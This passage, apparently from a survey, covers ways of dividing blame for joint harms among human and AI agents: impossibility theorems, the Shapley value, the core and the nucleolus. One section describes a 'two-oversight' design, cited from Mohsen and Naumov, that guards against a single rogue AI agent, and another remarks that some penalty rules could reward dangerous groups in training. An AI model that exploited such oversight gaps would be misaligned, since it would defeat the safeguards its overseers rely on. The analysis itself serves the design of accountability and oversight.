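Braham and van Hees prove that "if a responsibility game is uniform and complete, then it is dictatorial." A responsibility game consists of rules that turn people's choices into one of at least three outcomes, and the probabilities each person assigns to the others' choices. It is complete if somebody is responsible for every feature of the outcome, whatever people choose. It is uniform if everyone who bears any responsibility is responsible for exactly the same features. It is dictatorial if one person can force any outcome. The theorem also assumes that the choice most likely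 to make a person a cause of some feature is the one least likely to make them a cause of its absence.

The proof starts with a play in which everyone makes the choice most likely to make them a cause of some outcome x. By the last assumption, nobody could be responsible if x failed to occur. Completeness rules that out, so x must occur, which means the whole group can force it. Braham and van Hees then take the smallest group that can force x and use uniformity to show that it has only one member, who can also force every other outcome.

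Completeness is weaker than full allocation, because it requires only that somebody be responsible, not that the shares add up to the harm. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out shares that do. But it suggests that responsible people may have to answer for different things. Suppose a hiring committee splits equally among Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Ben and Alice work in the same field, and Charlie works in another. Someone who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the choice of field but not for the appointment of a man. Someone who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the appointment of a man but not for the choice of field. A harm with several such features may need a separate harm game for each.

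Braham and van Hees would rather accept this fragmentation than a dictator or a void. One practical argument they give is that if somebody is always responsible for a serious harm, decision-makers have reason to stop it from happening again.

### When foreseeability limits every share

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a theorem in which full allocation is one of the incompatible axioms. It expresses shares as fractions of the total responsibility for a type of outcome.

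| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attributability | An agent gets a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome. |
| Foreseeability bound | An agent's share is at most the probability of the outcome, given the agent's action and what it knew. |
| Non-vacuity | At least one agent's share reaches a fixed minimum. |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1. |

Completeness here means full allocation, unlike in Braham and van Hees's work.

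The theorem applies to systems with a feedback loop that includes at least one human and one AI agent, such as a doctor whose decisions feed back into the diagnostic program that advises her. It also assumes the following:

- Each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its human supervisor would do and what it decides by itself.
- The loop settles into a single stable pattern.
- An agent can foresee an outcome to some degree exactly when its action affects that outcome.

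An AI agent's autonomy is the product of two fractions: the proportion of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve, and the proportion of its beliefs that cannot be predicted from the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop, and |C| the number of agents in the smallest loop. According to the theorem, no division satisfies all four axioms if

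Λ > 1 − 1/|C|.

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two agents, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

In their proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga first pick a type of outcome that only the agents in the loop can affect, so attributability gives everyone else a share of zero. They then argue that each member of the loop must predict what an autonomous AI agent will do, which limits the member's foresight, and therefore its share, to 1 − Λ. The shares therefore add up to at most |C| × (1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ is above the threshold.

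The last step is arithmetic, since n shares that are each below 1/n can't add up to 1. It doesn't use non-vacuity. In an example with a trading system, the smallest loop has three members and Λ is 0.7. Each member's share is at most 0.3, so the total is at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility remains unallocated. Tibebu and Shemtaga also checked 3,000 simulated systems and found no exceptions, but they calculated the results from the same formulas. They acknowledge that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it fits real systems.

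The theorem therefore depends on the claim that autonomy limits every member's foresight to 1 − Λ, which the proof does not establish. An intermediate step bounds an agent's foresight by the outcome's ordinary frequency plus a term for what the agent's information adds, but the final limit omits the frequency. Suppose a loop of three members fails on 95 per cent of its runs, for reasons that no member can observe. Anyone who knows its record can foresee failure with a probability of about 0.95, however autonomous the AI agents are. The members' limits then add up to far more than 1.

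The foreseeability bound works poorly for rare harms, even when no AI is involved. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend, which has a 2 per cent chance of causing a crash, and a crash follows. Nobody else is at fault. The bound limits the driver's share to 2 per cent and leaves 98 per cent with nobody. Courts normally treat foreseeability as a threshold instead, so a driver who should have foreseen the danger is liable for the whole loss. The probability of a harm should not limit a share of responsibility for it just because both are numbers between 0 and 1.

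Rare harms also undermine Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. In arguing for it, they assume that the agents' limits add up to at least 1, which is false if everyone involved could foresee only a small risk.

Giving everyone outside the loop a share of zero has a further problem. An outsider's action can change the inputs to the equations that describe the members' behaviour, although, as Tibebu and Shemtaga reason, it does not change the equations themselves. An operator who gives the agents different instructions may well get a different result, so attributability does not exclude the operator.

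### Who could take the remainder

A remainder can still arise if a legislator or a company limits each agent's share. Suppose a loop of three agents causes a loss of $120,000 and no agent may bear more than 30 per cent of it. Their shares total at most $108,000, so at least $12,000 is left over.

One option is to require less than full allocation. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate that if the shares need to add up to only a fraction γ of the total, the threshold becomes 1 − γ/|C|. With γ at 0.9, the loop of three would be exactly on the threshold, and the victim would lose the unallocated $12,000. They regard such a remainder as a failure of governance. When the shares are only scores, a low total is easier to defend if they divide the group's blame, as Friedenberg and Halpern propose, instead of the harm. The fishermen without a common language would then divide a group blame of only 0.04. The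 same number of fish would still die, however, so this doesn't help anyone who needs compensation.

Another option is to use foresight to set each agent's share of the loss instead of a limit on it. Three agents with equal foresight would each bear a third, or $40,000. Tibebu and Shemtaga use this method for loops below their threshold. Above that threshold, the method violates the foreseeability bound but still assigns more of the loss to agents with more foresight.

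Operators could also pay the remainder. Jiang and Naumov suggest that for now the legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. This is a sensible default because owners and manufacturers decide how much autonomy an agent has and which other agents it works with. They could also be held liable even if they could not foresee the particular loss. But if several firms operate the agents, they need a rule for dividing the $12,000 among themselves.

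A compensation fund would avoid that further division. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates the victims of uninsured drivers from a levy on insurers. A similar fund for AI agents could pay the last $12,000, so the victim would be paid in full even though the blame added up to less than the loss. Operators whose agents had nothing to do with the harm would also contribute. Counting their contributions as blame would break the null player axiom, so it is better to treat them as insurance premiums.

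A company can also design a system so that somebody could always have prevented the harm. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, describe six factories that discharge waste in turn into three lakes. Each factory can choose between two of the lakes, four factories can reach each lake, and the fish in a lake die only if all four use it. A single AI agent that controlled every factory could always prevent this, but nothing would protect the fish if that agent failed. Mohsen and Naumov therefore give three agents two factories each, one of the first three to discharge and one of the last three.

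After the first three discharges, at most one lake is still in danger. Two of the remaining factories can reach it, and different agents control them. Either agent can save the fish by discharging into the other lake its factory can reach, so if the fish die, both agents are responsible. Mohsen and Naumov call this arrangement two-oversight and point out that it protects against a single rogue agent. They also prove that if some assignment of control makes at least k agents responsible for every harm, then some assignment does so with only k agents. Their algorithm finds such an assignment efficiently whenever one exists.

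The diffusion that Jiang and Naumov consider a defect is deliberate in this design. The design leaves no gap, but each of the two agents could have prevented the entire harm. Charging each agent for the harm it could have prevented would collect twice the loss, so the company would still need another rule to divide the loss between them.

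## Equal treatment, no blame for the uninvolved, and the Shapley value

The Shapley value is the best-known rule for dividing a joint loss in full. Lloyd Shapley derived it in 1953 from four axioms: full allocation, symmetry, the null player axiom, and additivity. Symmetry and the null player axiom concern agents' contributions. Agent i's contribution to a coalition S is the harm it adds by joining, D(S with i) − D(S). Additivity concerns the shares when two harm games are added together.

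| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | If D(S with i) = D(S with j) for every coalition S that contains neither agent, then b(i) = b(j). |
| Null player axiom | If D(S with i) = D(S) for every coalition S, then b(i) = 0. |
| Additivity | If D and E are harm games with the same agents, each agent's share of D + E is its share of D plus its share of E. |

The game D + E is the table formed by adding the corresponding entries of D and E. Two factories that each dump 20 kg of pollutant are symmetric, and the blameless ambulance service added to *Webb* is a null player. In the faulty purchase order, no two agents are symmetric and none is a null player, so the axioms about symmetric and null players do not determine the shares directly.

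### Averaging over every order

An agent's Shapley value is the harm it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join. Three agents can join in six orders. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 90 | 0 |
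| C, B, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 70 | 40 | 10 |

Each row adds up to 120, so the averages do too. The first row shows the order in which the agents actually acted. Using that row alone would charge C the whole cost of the second batch only because C acted last, even though the batch required faults by all three agents. Averaging over all the orders removes this advantage of acting early.

With many agents, it is quicker to group together the orders in which the same coalition comes before agent i. The formula is then

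b(i) = the sum of |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [D(S with i) − D(S)] over all coalitions S that leave out i.

Here |S| is the number of agents in S, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For three agents it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when S has two. A's share is therefore 30/3 + 90/6 + 30/6 + 120/3 = 70.

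### Splitting each part of the harm

The same shares follow from dividing each part of the loss equally among the agents whose faults it required.

| Part of the loss | Faults required | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse rent, 30 | A | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| First batch, 60 | A and B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Second batch, 30 | A, B and C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total, 120 | | 70 | 40 | 10 |

This version is probably easier to explain to someone who has to pay, and it works for every harm game. A coalition's part is its D(S) minus the parts of all the smaller coalitions inside it, and it can be negative. Suppose two factories each dump enough to kill the fish, and count that harm as 1. Each factory alone has a part of 1. Together they also do a harm of 1, so the pair's part is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Splitting the pair's part equally gives each factory a share of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

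### The same shares from either table

Mu and Najib apply the Shapley value to their two cars at a snowy junction. The chance of a crash is 1 if neither brakes, 0.6 if only the second does, 0.2 if only the first does, and 0.12 if both do. The first car adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it joins the coalition of cars that don't brake first, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it joins second. Its share is the average, 0.64. The second car adds 0.08 or 0.4, so its share is 0.24. The shares total 0.88, the part of the risk that the snow does not account for. The 0.12 doesn't need to be subtracted beforehand because, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out, subtracting the empty coalition's value from every entry leaves all the contributions unchanged. If braking always stopped the second car, the shares would be 0.4 for the first car and 0.6 for the second.

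As with the purchase order, the table of avoidable harm gives the same shares. In that table, the first car adds 0.8 if it joins first and 0.88 − 0.4 = 0.48 if it joins second. In general, an agent's contribution to S there is

D\*(S with i) − D\*(S) = D(N without S) − D(N without S and i).

The right-hand side is the agent's contribution, in the original table, to the coalition of all the other agents outside S, which has n − |S| − 1 members. Swapping |S| and n − |S| − 1 leaves the fraction in the Shapley formula unchanged, so every contribution keeps its weight.

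### Shapley's theorem

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies full allocation, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. The proof uses the parts described above, in each of which a harm happens only if all the members of some coalition T are at fault. Agents outside T are null players, so they bear no blame. The members of T are symmetric, so they bear equal shares, and full allocation makes those shares add up to the harm. These three axioms therefore determine the shares for each part. Every harm game is a sum of such parts, so additivity determines the shares for the whole game.

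A company with one incident to settle does not have to accept the axioms for every imaginable harm. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms need to hold only for the incident's subgames, in which only some of the agents can be at fault, and for games made by adding and subtracting those subgames.

Additivity is the hardest of the four to defend as a principle of fairness, because it does not describe anything that an agent might deserve. It does have a practical advantage, since a court gets the same result whether it divides the rent and the two batches separately or together. Mu and Najib call the plain version, which adds the shares from two separate games, "uninteresting and not particularly useful". They also show that responsibility for outcomes does not add up in this way. A car can bear responsibility for a crash, but no car is responsible for the outcome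 "a crash or no crash", because one or the other is certain.

### Young's theorem

Young's theorem replaces both additivity and the null player axiom with contribution monotonicity. Applying that axiom in both directions gives a weaker condition called marginality, which requires an agent's shares in two games to be equal if its contributions are the same in both. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that marginality is enough for the theorem.

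The null player axiom then follows from the others. If there is no harm, all agents are symmetric and their shares add up to zero, so each share is zero. A null player contributes nothing in any other case either, so its share must also be zero there.

Young's proof builds up a case one part at a time. For the purchase order, it goes as follows.

1. Suppose the only loss is the $30,000 for the second batch. It required all three faults, so the agents are symmetric and each pays $10,000.
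2. Add the $60,000 for the first batch, which required only A and B. C's contributions have not changed, so it still pays $10,000. A and B are symmetric in this case, so they split the remaining $80,000 and pay $40,000 each.
3. Add the $30,000 rent, which required only A. The contributions of B and C have not changed, so they still pay $40,000 and $10,000. A pays the remaining $70,000.

The general proof extends this reasoning by induction on the number of parts. Suppose the theorem holds for every game with fewer parts. If an agent is not involved in every part, deleting the parts that do not involve it leaves its contributions unchanged. Its share is therefore the same as in the smaller game, where by assumption it equals the agent's Shapley value. The agents involved in every part are symmetric, so they split the remainder equally, as they do under the Shapley value.

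A uniqueness theorem can fail if the rule has to cover only some kinds of game, because the axioms then apply to fewer cases. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, notes that Shapley's own theorem fails for games in which a larger coalition always does strictly more harm. Such games have no null players, so the null player axiom never applies, and equal division satisfies the other three axioms. Pintér uses a new proof of Young's theorem to show that the theorem still holds for these games. It also holds for games in which adding an agent never reduces the harm, as in the purchase order. Young's theorem is therefore the stronger argument for using the Shapley value to divide harms.

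Contribution monotonicity also has more moral content than additivity, because it protects an agent from paying more because of harm that others caused. If the warehouse rent had been $60,000, A would pay $100,000, and B and C would pay the same as before. Equal division would instead raise everyone's share from $40,000 to $50,000. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* observes that, in games about gains, the axiom also deters players from deliberately underperforming. The axiom does not guarantee performance monotonicity, so an agent that improves the joint result may still get more blame.

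### Dividing a group's blame

Friedenberg and Halpern apply Young's three axioms to blame by replacing D(S) with the group blame of S, which already accounts for the difficulty of coordinating. An agent's contribution is the amount by which joining a group raises that group's blame. By Young's theorem, the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies the axioms. No share can be negative, because adding agents to a group never lowers its blame.

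In their example, a committee voted down a bill. One of the five members who voted no believed that she could have joined in social pressure and, at an extra cost of 2,000, also changed her own vote. The table shows how her share of the blame changes with her beliefs and her vote.

| What changes | Group blame | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote would have cost 500, not 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
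| Social pressure would have been 40 per cent less effective | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Social pressure would have cost 50 per cent more | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| The others were 40 per cent likely to vote yes, not 60 per cent | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Making it easier for her to change her vote does not affect the group's blame, because the best plan for all seven members was to apply pressure and leave her vote alone. But the best plan for some smaller groups included changing her vote, so she contributes more to them. Her share rises, and the share of each of the other six falls from about 0.053 to 0.045. When pressure is less effective, the group's blame falls because it could have achieved less, but her share rises slightly because her own vote matters more.

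The method works less well in the fishermen example, which motivated it. If the group's blame is 0.72 and all 100 fishermen are symmetric, each gets 0.0072, which is near zero, like the score from the one-at-a-time test. Unlike those scores, the shares add up to the group's blame, which matters if they determine payments. But a share this low would still give an individual fisherman little reason to change.

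Some philosophers doubt that group blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility can resemble the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients rather than a fixed amount from each. They think Cooper would reject full allocation in such cases.

### Intent, negligence and weighted shares

Symmetry compares agents only by the harm they add. Suppose B had deliberately switched off its check to finish sooner, while A and C had made honest mistakes. The harm game would be the same, so the Shapley value would still give each agent the same share of the blame as before.

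A weighted Shapley value accounts for such differences. A judge or a company gives each agent a weight, and the agents involved in a part of the harm split it in proportion to their weights instead of equally. If B's weight is 3 and the others' weights are 1, A pays $15,000 and B $45,000 for the first batch. For the second, A pays $6,000, B $18,000 and C $6,000. A still pays all the rent. The totals are $51,000 for A, $63,000 for B and $6,000 for C.

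The judgment in *Webb* fits this pattern, since weights of 1 for the bank and 3 for the hospital trust give exactly the division the court ordered.

With fixed weights, the rule violates symmetry but satisfies full allocation, additivity, the null player axiom and contribution monotonicity. If the weights change from case to case, it also violates contribution monotonicity. Raising B's weight cut C's share from $10,000 to $6,000, although C's contributions were the same. A judge who thinks fault is relative may accept this, but the axioms do not determine the weights, so someone has to justify them separately.

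Weights can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Suppose two factories each dump enough to kill the fish, A by accident and B on purpose, so A has a weight of 1 and B a weight of 3. Each factory has a part of 1, and the pair has a part of −1. Dividing the negative part by weight gives A 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 of the harm and B only 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, so the deliberate polluter gets less of the blame. The table of avoidable harm doesn't have this problem. Neither factory alone could have saved the fish, but the two together could have, so the only part is a positive one for the pair, and B gets three quarters of the blame. The two tables always give the same Shapley value, but with weights they can give opposite results. Anyone using weights should therefore choose a table without negative parts, but for some incidents both tables have them.

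### Charging agents that made no difference

The null player axiom seems obvious for blame but is controversial for benefits. In *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) object that it would justify excluding unemployed people from any share of national income. They add that need, vulnerability or mere membership may also justify a share.

They propose a weaker axiom, null player neutrality. Suppose an incident grows because of extra harm to which agent i contributes nothing. The agent's share may change, but the change may depend only on the total amount of the extra harm, not on which other agents caused it. They also use linearity, which extends additivity to games multiplied by any number. They prove that a rule satisfies full allocation, symmetry, linearity and null player neutrality exactly when each share is

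b(i) = α × (equal share) + (1 − α) × (Shapley share),

where α can be any number. For the purchase order, the shares in thousands of dollars are as follows.

| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 | 40 | −20 |
| 0 (Shapley value) | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| 1 (equal division) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

B's share never changes because its Shapley share equals a third of the loss. In the first row, C is rewarded for its negligence, and in the last, it bears the largest share although it contributed the least. Neutrality alone is therefore too weak. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues compare their theorem with earlier ones that use stronger axioms. If a null player may never get a negative share of a positive total, α cannot be below zero. A weak version of contribution monotonicity, which applies only if the total does not fall either, limits α to between 0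 and 1.

*Null or Nullifying Players* (van den Brink, 2007) replaces the null player axiom with a different requirement, that nullifying players get nothing. A nullifying player reduces the value of every coalition it joins to zero. A fourth agent would be one if its fault would have crashed the company's systems before anyone could lease a warehouse or order anything. Equal division is the only rule that satisfies this requirement along with full allocation, symmetry and linearity.

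The proof resembles Shapley's but splits the table into single entries. In a game where only one coalition T causes harm and T leaves out some agents, those agents are nullifying and receive no blame. The total to be divided is also zero, since all the agents together cause no harm in this game, so the members of T receive no blame either. Only the entry for all the agents together leads to any blame, and symmetry divides it equally.

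So full allocation, symmetry and linearity don't settle whether C pays $10,000 or $40,000. That depends on which agents must pay nothing. The new axiom does little when dividing blame, because any group that includes a nullifying agent causes no harm, so there is no loss to divide. The null player axiom protects uninvolved agents when there is a real loss. With α at 0.5, the ambulance service in *Webb* would owe about £27,700 for an injury it did nothing to cause. Such a payment may make sense in an insurance scheme, but not as blame.

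### How people divide rewards

Experiments can test whether people accept these axioms. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked 286 people to divide money among three others. The deciders had no stake in the result and saw how much each pair of recipients, and all three together, could earn. In one version of the experiment, the recipients earned objects by answering quiz questions, and the objects were worth money only in combination, like a left shoe and a right shoe. In a second version, the recipients got the same objects at random. In the third, the deciders advised three imaginary musicians on how to split a fee.

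One trio of musicians could earn $900 together, while its pairs could earn $800, $600 and $400. The Shapley value gives them $400, $300 and $200, but on average people gave them $374, $296 and $231, which is closer to equal. De Clippel and Rozen found that average divisions closely fitted a mixture of the Shapley value and equal division, the family of rules that null player neutrality allows. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 in both versions with objects and 0.61 in the version with musicians. These estimates exclude 12 people who divided the money unequally even when all three recipients were symmetric.

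The deciders' average divisions were consistent with symmetry and mostly with additivity, but not with the null player axiom. They gave a recipient who added nothing to any group an average of $11 to $13 out of $60, or $95 out of $600 in the musicians' version. Only 27 to 35 per cent of deciders, depending on the version, followed the axiom.

In those games, nobody could earn anything alone. d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, included games where some players could. They ran two online experiments, with 75 and 74 participants after excluding careless answers. Participants divided 60 pieces of gold among three players of a video game. In one case, player A could earn 10 alone and the others nothing, but the Shapley value was 25 each for A and B and 10 for C, because B added more to the groups it joined. In games of this type, most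 participants chose a division between equal shares and giving everything to A. They gave more weight to what each player could earn alone than the Shapley value does.

In D'Eon and Larson's experiment, symmetry held in 87 per cent of the divisions to which it applied. The null player got nothing in only 11 per cent. Additivity was less well supported than in de Clippel and Rozen's games. D'Eon and Larson compared games whose totals were the same and whose single-player values differed by equal amounts, so additivity required identical divisions. Only 58 per cent of the comparisons met this requirement, and most of those came from participants who always divided equally.

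Participants satisfied weaker forms of monotonicity more often. In at least 89 per cent of divisions in each experiment, a player whose contributions were never smaller than another's got at least as much as that player. In two tests of coalitional monotonicity, 97 and 77 per cent of participants complied. Participants therefore accepted that larger contributions deserve larger shares, but not the exact amounts the Shapley value assigns.

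These results are weaker evidence about blame because both experiments were about dividing rewards. One of d'Eon and Larson's participants remarked that players of such games usually share their loot equally, regardless of what each contributed, and d'Eon and Larson suggest that people might calculate more carefully when dividing losses. People who generously give a few pieces of gold to a player who added nothing might well refuse to penalize an agent that did no harm.

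## Shares that no group can reject, and their conflict with monotonicity

The axioms behind the Shapley value concern individual agents, whereas the core condition concerns groups. A full allocation is in the core if every coalition S pays at least the harm it would have caused alone:

b(S) ≥ D(S),

where b(S) is the sum of the members' shares. Since wrongdoers cannot withdraw from a harm already done, the objection comes from the agents outside S. If S pays less than D(S), the others pay more than D(N) − D(S), which is their own avoidable harm. They can object that they would have prevented less harm than they are paying for, even if all of them had behaved well.

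For the faulty purchase order, the conditions are as follows, in thousands of dollars.

| Coalition | Pays at least | So the other agents pay at most |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | B and C: 90 |
| B | 0 | A and C: 120 |
| C | 0 | A and B: 120 |
| A and B | 90 | C: 30 |
| A and C | 30 | B: 90 |
| B and C | 0 | A: 120 |

The Shapley shares of 70, 40 and 10 meet all six conditions. Equal division fails because it assigns A and B a combined 80, although they would have caused a loss of 90 without C. It also assigns C 40, although a proper review would have saved only 30. The core still allows many divisions, since A's share can be anything from 30 to 120.

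### When every division is open to objection

Sometimes the core is empty, as it is for the two factories that each dump enough pollutant to kill the fish. If that harm counts as 1, each factory's share must be at least 1, because it would have caused the whole harm alone, but the shares must add up to 1. A factory that has to pay anything can object that the fish would have died even without its pollutant. Both factories would be right, and if a court accepted both objections, neither would pay.

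Bondareva and Shapley independently found a general test for an empty core in the 1960s. *Cooperative Games* explains it in terms of time. Each agent divides one unit of time among the coalitions it belongs to. If a coalition's members spend some fraction of that unit working together in it, the coalition produces that fraction of its harm. The core is empty exactly when some timetable produces more total harm than D(N). If each of the two factories spends all its time alone, they produce a total harm of 2, which is more than the D(N) of 1. If any two of three factories would have killed the fish, each factory can spend half its time with each of the others, and the three pairs produce a total harm of 1.5, which is also more than 1.

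For an all-or-nothing harm such as the death of the fish, the core contains a division only if at least one agent could have prevented the harm by itself. Any agent that could not have done so must get a share of zero. None of the 100 fishermen could have prevented the harm alone, so the core is also empty for them.

Reversing the inequality helps in some of these cases. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) divides a phone's battery use among its apps and requires each group of apps to bear at most what it would have used alone. Such a division always exists if an app adds no more battery use to a larger group of running apps than to a smaller group inside it. The two factories fit this pattern, and the reversed condition allows any division between them.

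Neither version works for every harm. Suppose two votes would have been enough to halt the faulty software update, and none of the four agents voted to halt it. One agent's failure to vote would have done no harm if the others had voted, so under the reversed condition no agent can be given any blame. One agent's vote would not have stopped the update either, so the same is true under the original condition. The Shapley value still gives each agent a quarter of the blame. The core is therefore too demanding to require for every joint harm, though it is a reasonable requirement where it can be met.

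### The nucleolus

When the core contains many divisions, the nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, selects one of them. A coalition's margin is its members' total share of the harm minus the harm the coalition would have caused alone. The nucleolus makes the smallest margin as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

1. If C pays c, its margin is c, and the margin of A and B together is (120 − c) − 90 = 30 − c. The smaller of these is largest when both are 15, so C pays 15.
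2. A and B pay the remaining 105. If B pays b, its margin is b, and A's margin is (105 − b) − 30 = 75 − b. These are equal when B pays 37.5.
3. A pays the remaining 67.5.

The other two margins, for A with C and for B with C, are both 52.5, so they do not affect the result. The nucleolus lies in the core whenever the core is not empty, because a core division gives every coalition a margin of at least zero.

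Schmeidler considered only divisions that assign each agent at least the harm it would have caused alone. No such division exists for the two factories. Without that restriction, the nucleolus assigns each factory half of the harm.

A simpler way to choose is to take the core division with the most equal shares. For the purchase order, C's share can be at most 30, so C takes 30 and A and B split the remaining 90.

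| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Nucleolus | 67.5 | 37.5 | 15 |
| Most equal core division | 45 | 45 | 30 |

No group can reject any of these divisions on the grounds of harm alone. But the most equal division can make an agent's share depend on harm it had no part in. If the warehouse rent had been $60,000 instead of $30,000, the shares would have been $60,000, $60,000 and $30,000. B would have paid $15,000 more because of a lease that only A's fault caused.

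### Young's five-agent example

If new evidence shows that a coalition S would have done more harm than investigators had thought, and no other entry in the table changes, coalitional monotonicity requires that no member of S gets a smaller share. Contribution monotonicity implies this axiom, because when D(S) rises, each member of S adds more harm by joining the rest of S, and its other contributions stay the same. The Shapley value satisfies contribution monotonicity, so it also satisfies coalitional monotonicity.

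Young proved that with five or more agents, a rule that chooses from the core whenever the core is non-empty cannot satisfy coalitional monotonicity. His proof uses two tables of harm.

| Coalition | Harm at first | Harm after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 12 |
| All five | 11 | 12 |

Any coalition not listed causes as much harm as the most harmful listed coalition inside it, or none if it contains none of them.

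Each agent belongs to exactly three of the first five coalitions, so the blame those coalitions bear adds up to three times the total of 11, or 33. Their minimums of 3, 3, 9, 9 and 9 also add up to 33, so each coalition must bear exactly its minimum. Agents 1, 2, 4 and 5 together bear 9 of the 11, which leaves 2 for agent 3. Agents 3 and 5 together bear 3, so agent 5 bears 1. The remaining three conditions then require agents 1 and 2 to bear 1 together, agents 1 and 4 to bear 7, and agents 2 and 4 to bear 8, and only one division satisfies them all.

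After the change, the minimums add up to 36, which is again three times the total, so the core again contains a single division.

| Agent | Core share at first | Core share after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |

The shares of agents 2 and 4 each fall by 1, although the only coalitions that became more harmful contain both of them. The axiom covers a rise in one table entry at a time, and two entries rose here, but the changes can be made one after the other. If the total rises to 12 first, the core is still not empty, and the axiom requires that no share fall. If the joint harm of agents 1, 2, 4 and 5 then rises to 12, the axiom requires that none of their shares fall. A core rule cannot satisfy the axiom at both steps. Over the two steps, the Shapley value raises the shares of agents 1, 2, 4 and 5 by 0.35 each and lowers agent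 3's by 0.4.

Arin (2010), in *Monotonic core solutions*, points out that the core of each of Young's two games contains only one division. He therefore asks whether a core rule could at least be monotonic whenever some pair of core divisions allows it, and proves that no core rule can do this in every case.

### The conflict with four agents

Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extended Young's result to four agents. With three agents, they found infinitely many core rules that satisfy coalitional monotonicity.

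A short proof by Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, shows why four agents are enough to produce the conflict. For example, suppose two AI agents, W1 and W2, each write a payment, and two others, R1 and R2, can each approve only one. If one reviewer rejects a payment, it goes to the other. Every false payment that gets through costs the company $12,000 and requires one careless writer and one careless reviewer. All four are careless, so the company loses $24,000. Any smaller coalition with at least one writer and one reviewer would have cost the company $12,000 if only its members had been careless, and any other coalition would have cost it nothing.

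Now suppose we learn from the logs that R1 could have approved both payments when both writers were careless. The harm of the group W1, W2 and R1 rises from $12,000 to $24,000, and nothing else in the table changes. These three must now pay the whole loss, so R2 pays nothing. W1 and R2 must pay at least $12,000 together, so W1 pays at least $12,000. By the same reasoning, W2 pays at least $12,000, so R1 pays nothing.

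Under coalitional monotonicity, the new evidence cannot have lowered R1's share, so R1 must also have paid nothing before the evidence appeared. Similar evidence about each of the other agents leads to the same conclusion for them. All four would then have paid nothing for a loss of $24,000, which contradicts full allocation. Adding agents that make no difference extends the proof to any larger number of agents.

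| Agent | Either rule, before the evidence | Nucleolus, after it | Shapley value, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| W2 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| R1 | $6,000 | $0 | $7,000 |
| R2 | $6,000 | $0 | $3,000 |

Under the nucleolus, R1's operator benefits from producing evidence that R1 could have let more false payments through. The Shapley value raises R1's share instead, but the resulting division is outside the core because W2 and R1 together pay $14,000, which is more than the $12,000 their good behaviour would have saved.

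The game theorist Michael Maschler concluded that anyone who considers monotonicity essential, for example because it provides incentives, must sometimes discard the core and should not recommend the nucleolus. His argument is strongest when shares are used as training penalties, because if an agent's penalty falls as its group becomes more dangerous, training favors more dangerous groups. The case for the core is stronger in a lawsuit, where W2 and R1 can specifically object to paying for $2,000 of harm that they could not have prevented.

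Izquierdo and Rafels also tried a weaker condition than the core, the bargaining set. Under it, an objection does not count if another agent can answer it with a counter-objection. The name comes from games about dividing gains, where an objection is a threat to form a different coalition. With four or more agents, choosing shares from this larger set still conflicts with coalitional monotonicity.

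### Monotonicity in the total

A weaker axiom, monotonicity in the total, requires only that no agent's share falls when D(N) rises and the rest of the table stays the same. Some core rules satisfy it, such as the per capita nucleolus, which divides each coalition's margin by its number of members before comparing margins. *Aggregate monotonic stable single‐valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) proves that a core rule can satisfy this axiom together with symmetry and the dummy player property. Under the dummy player property, if an agent adds the same harm to every coalition as it would cause alone, its share equals that harm.

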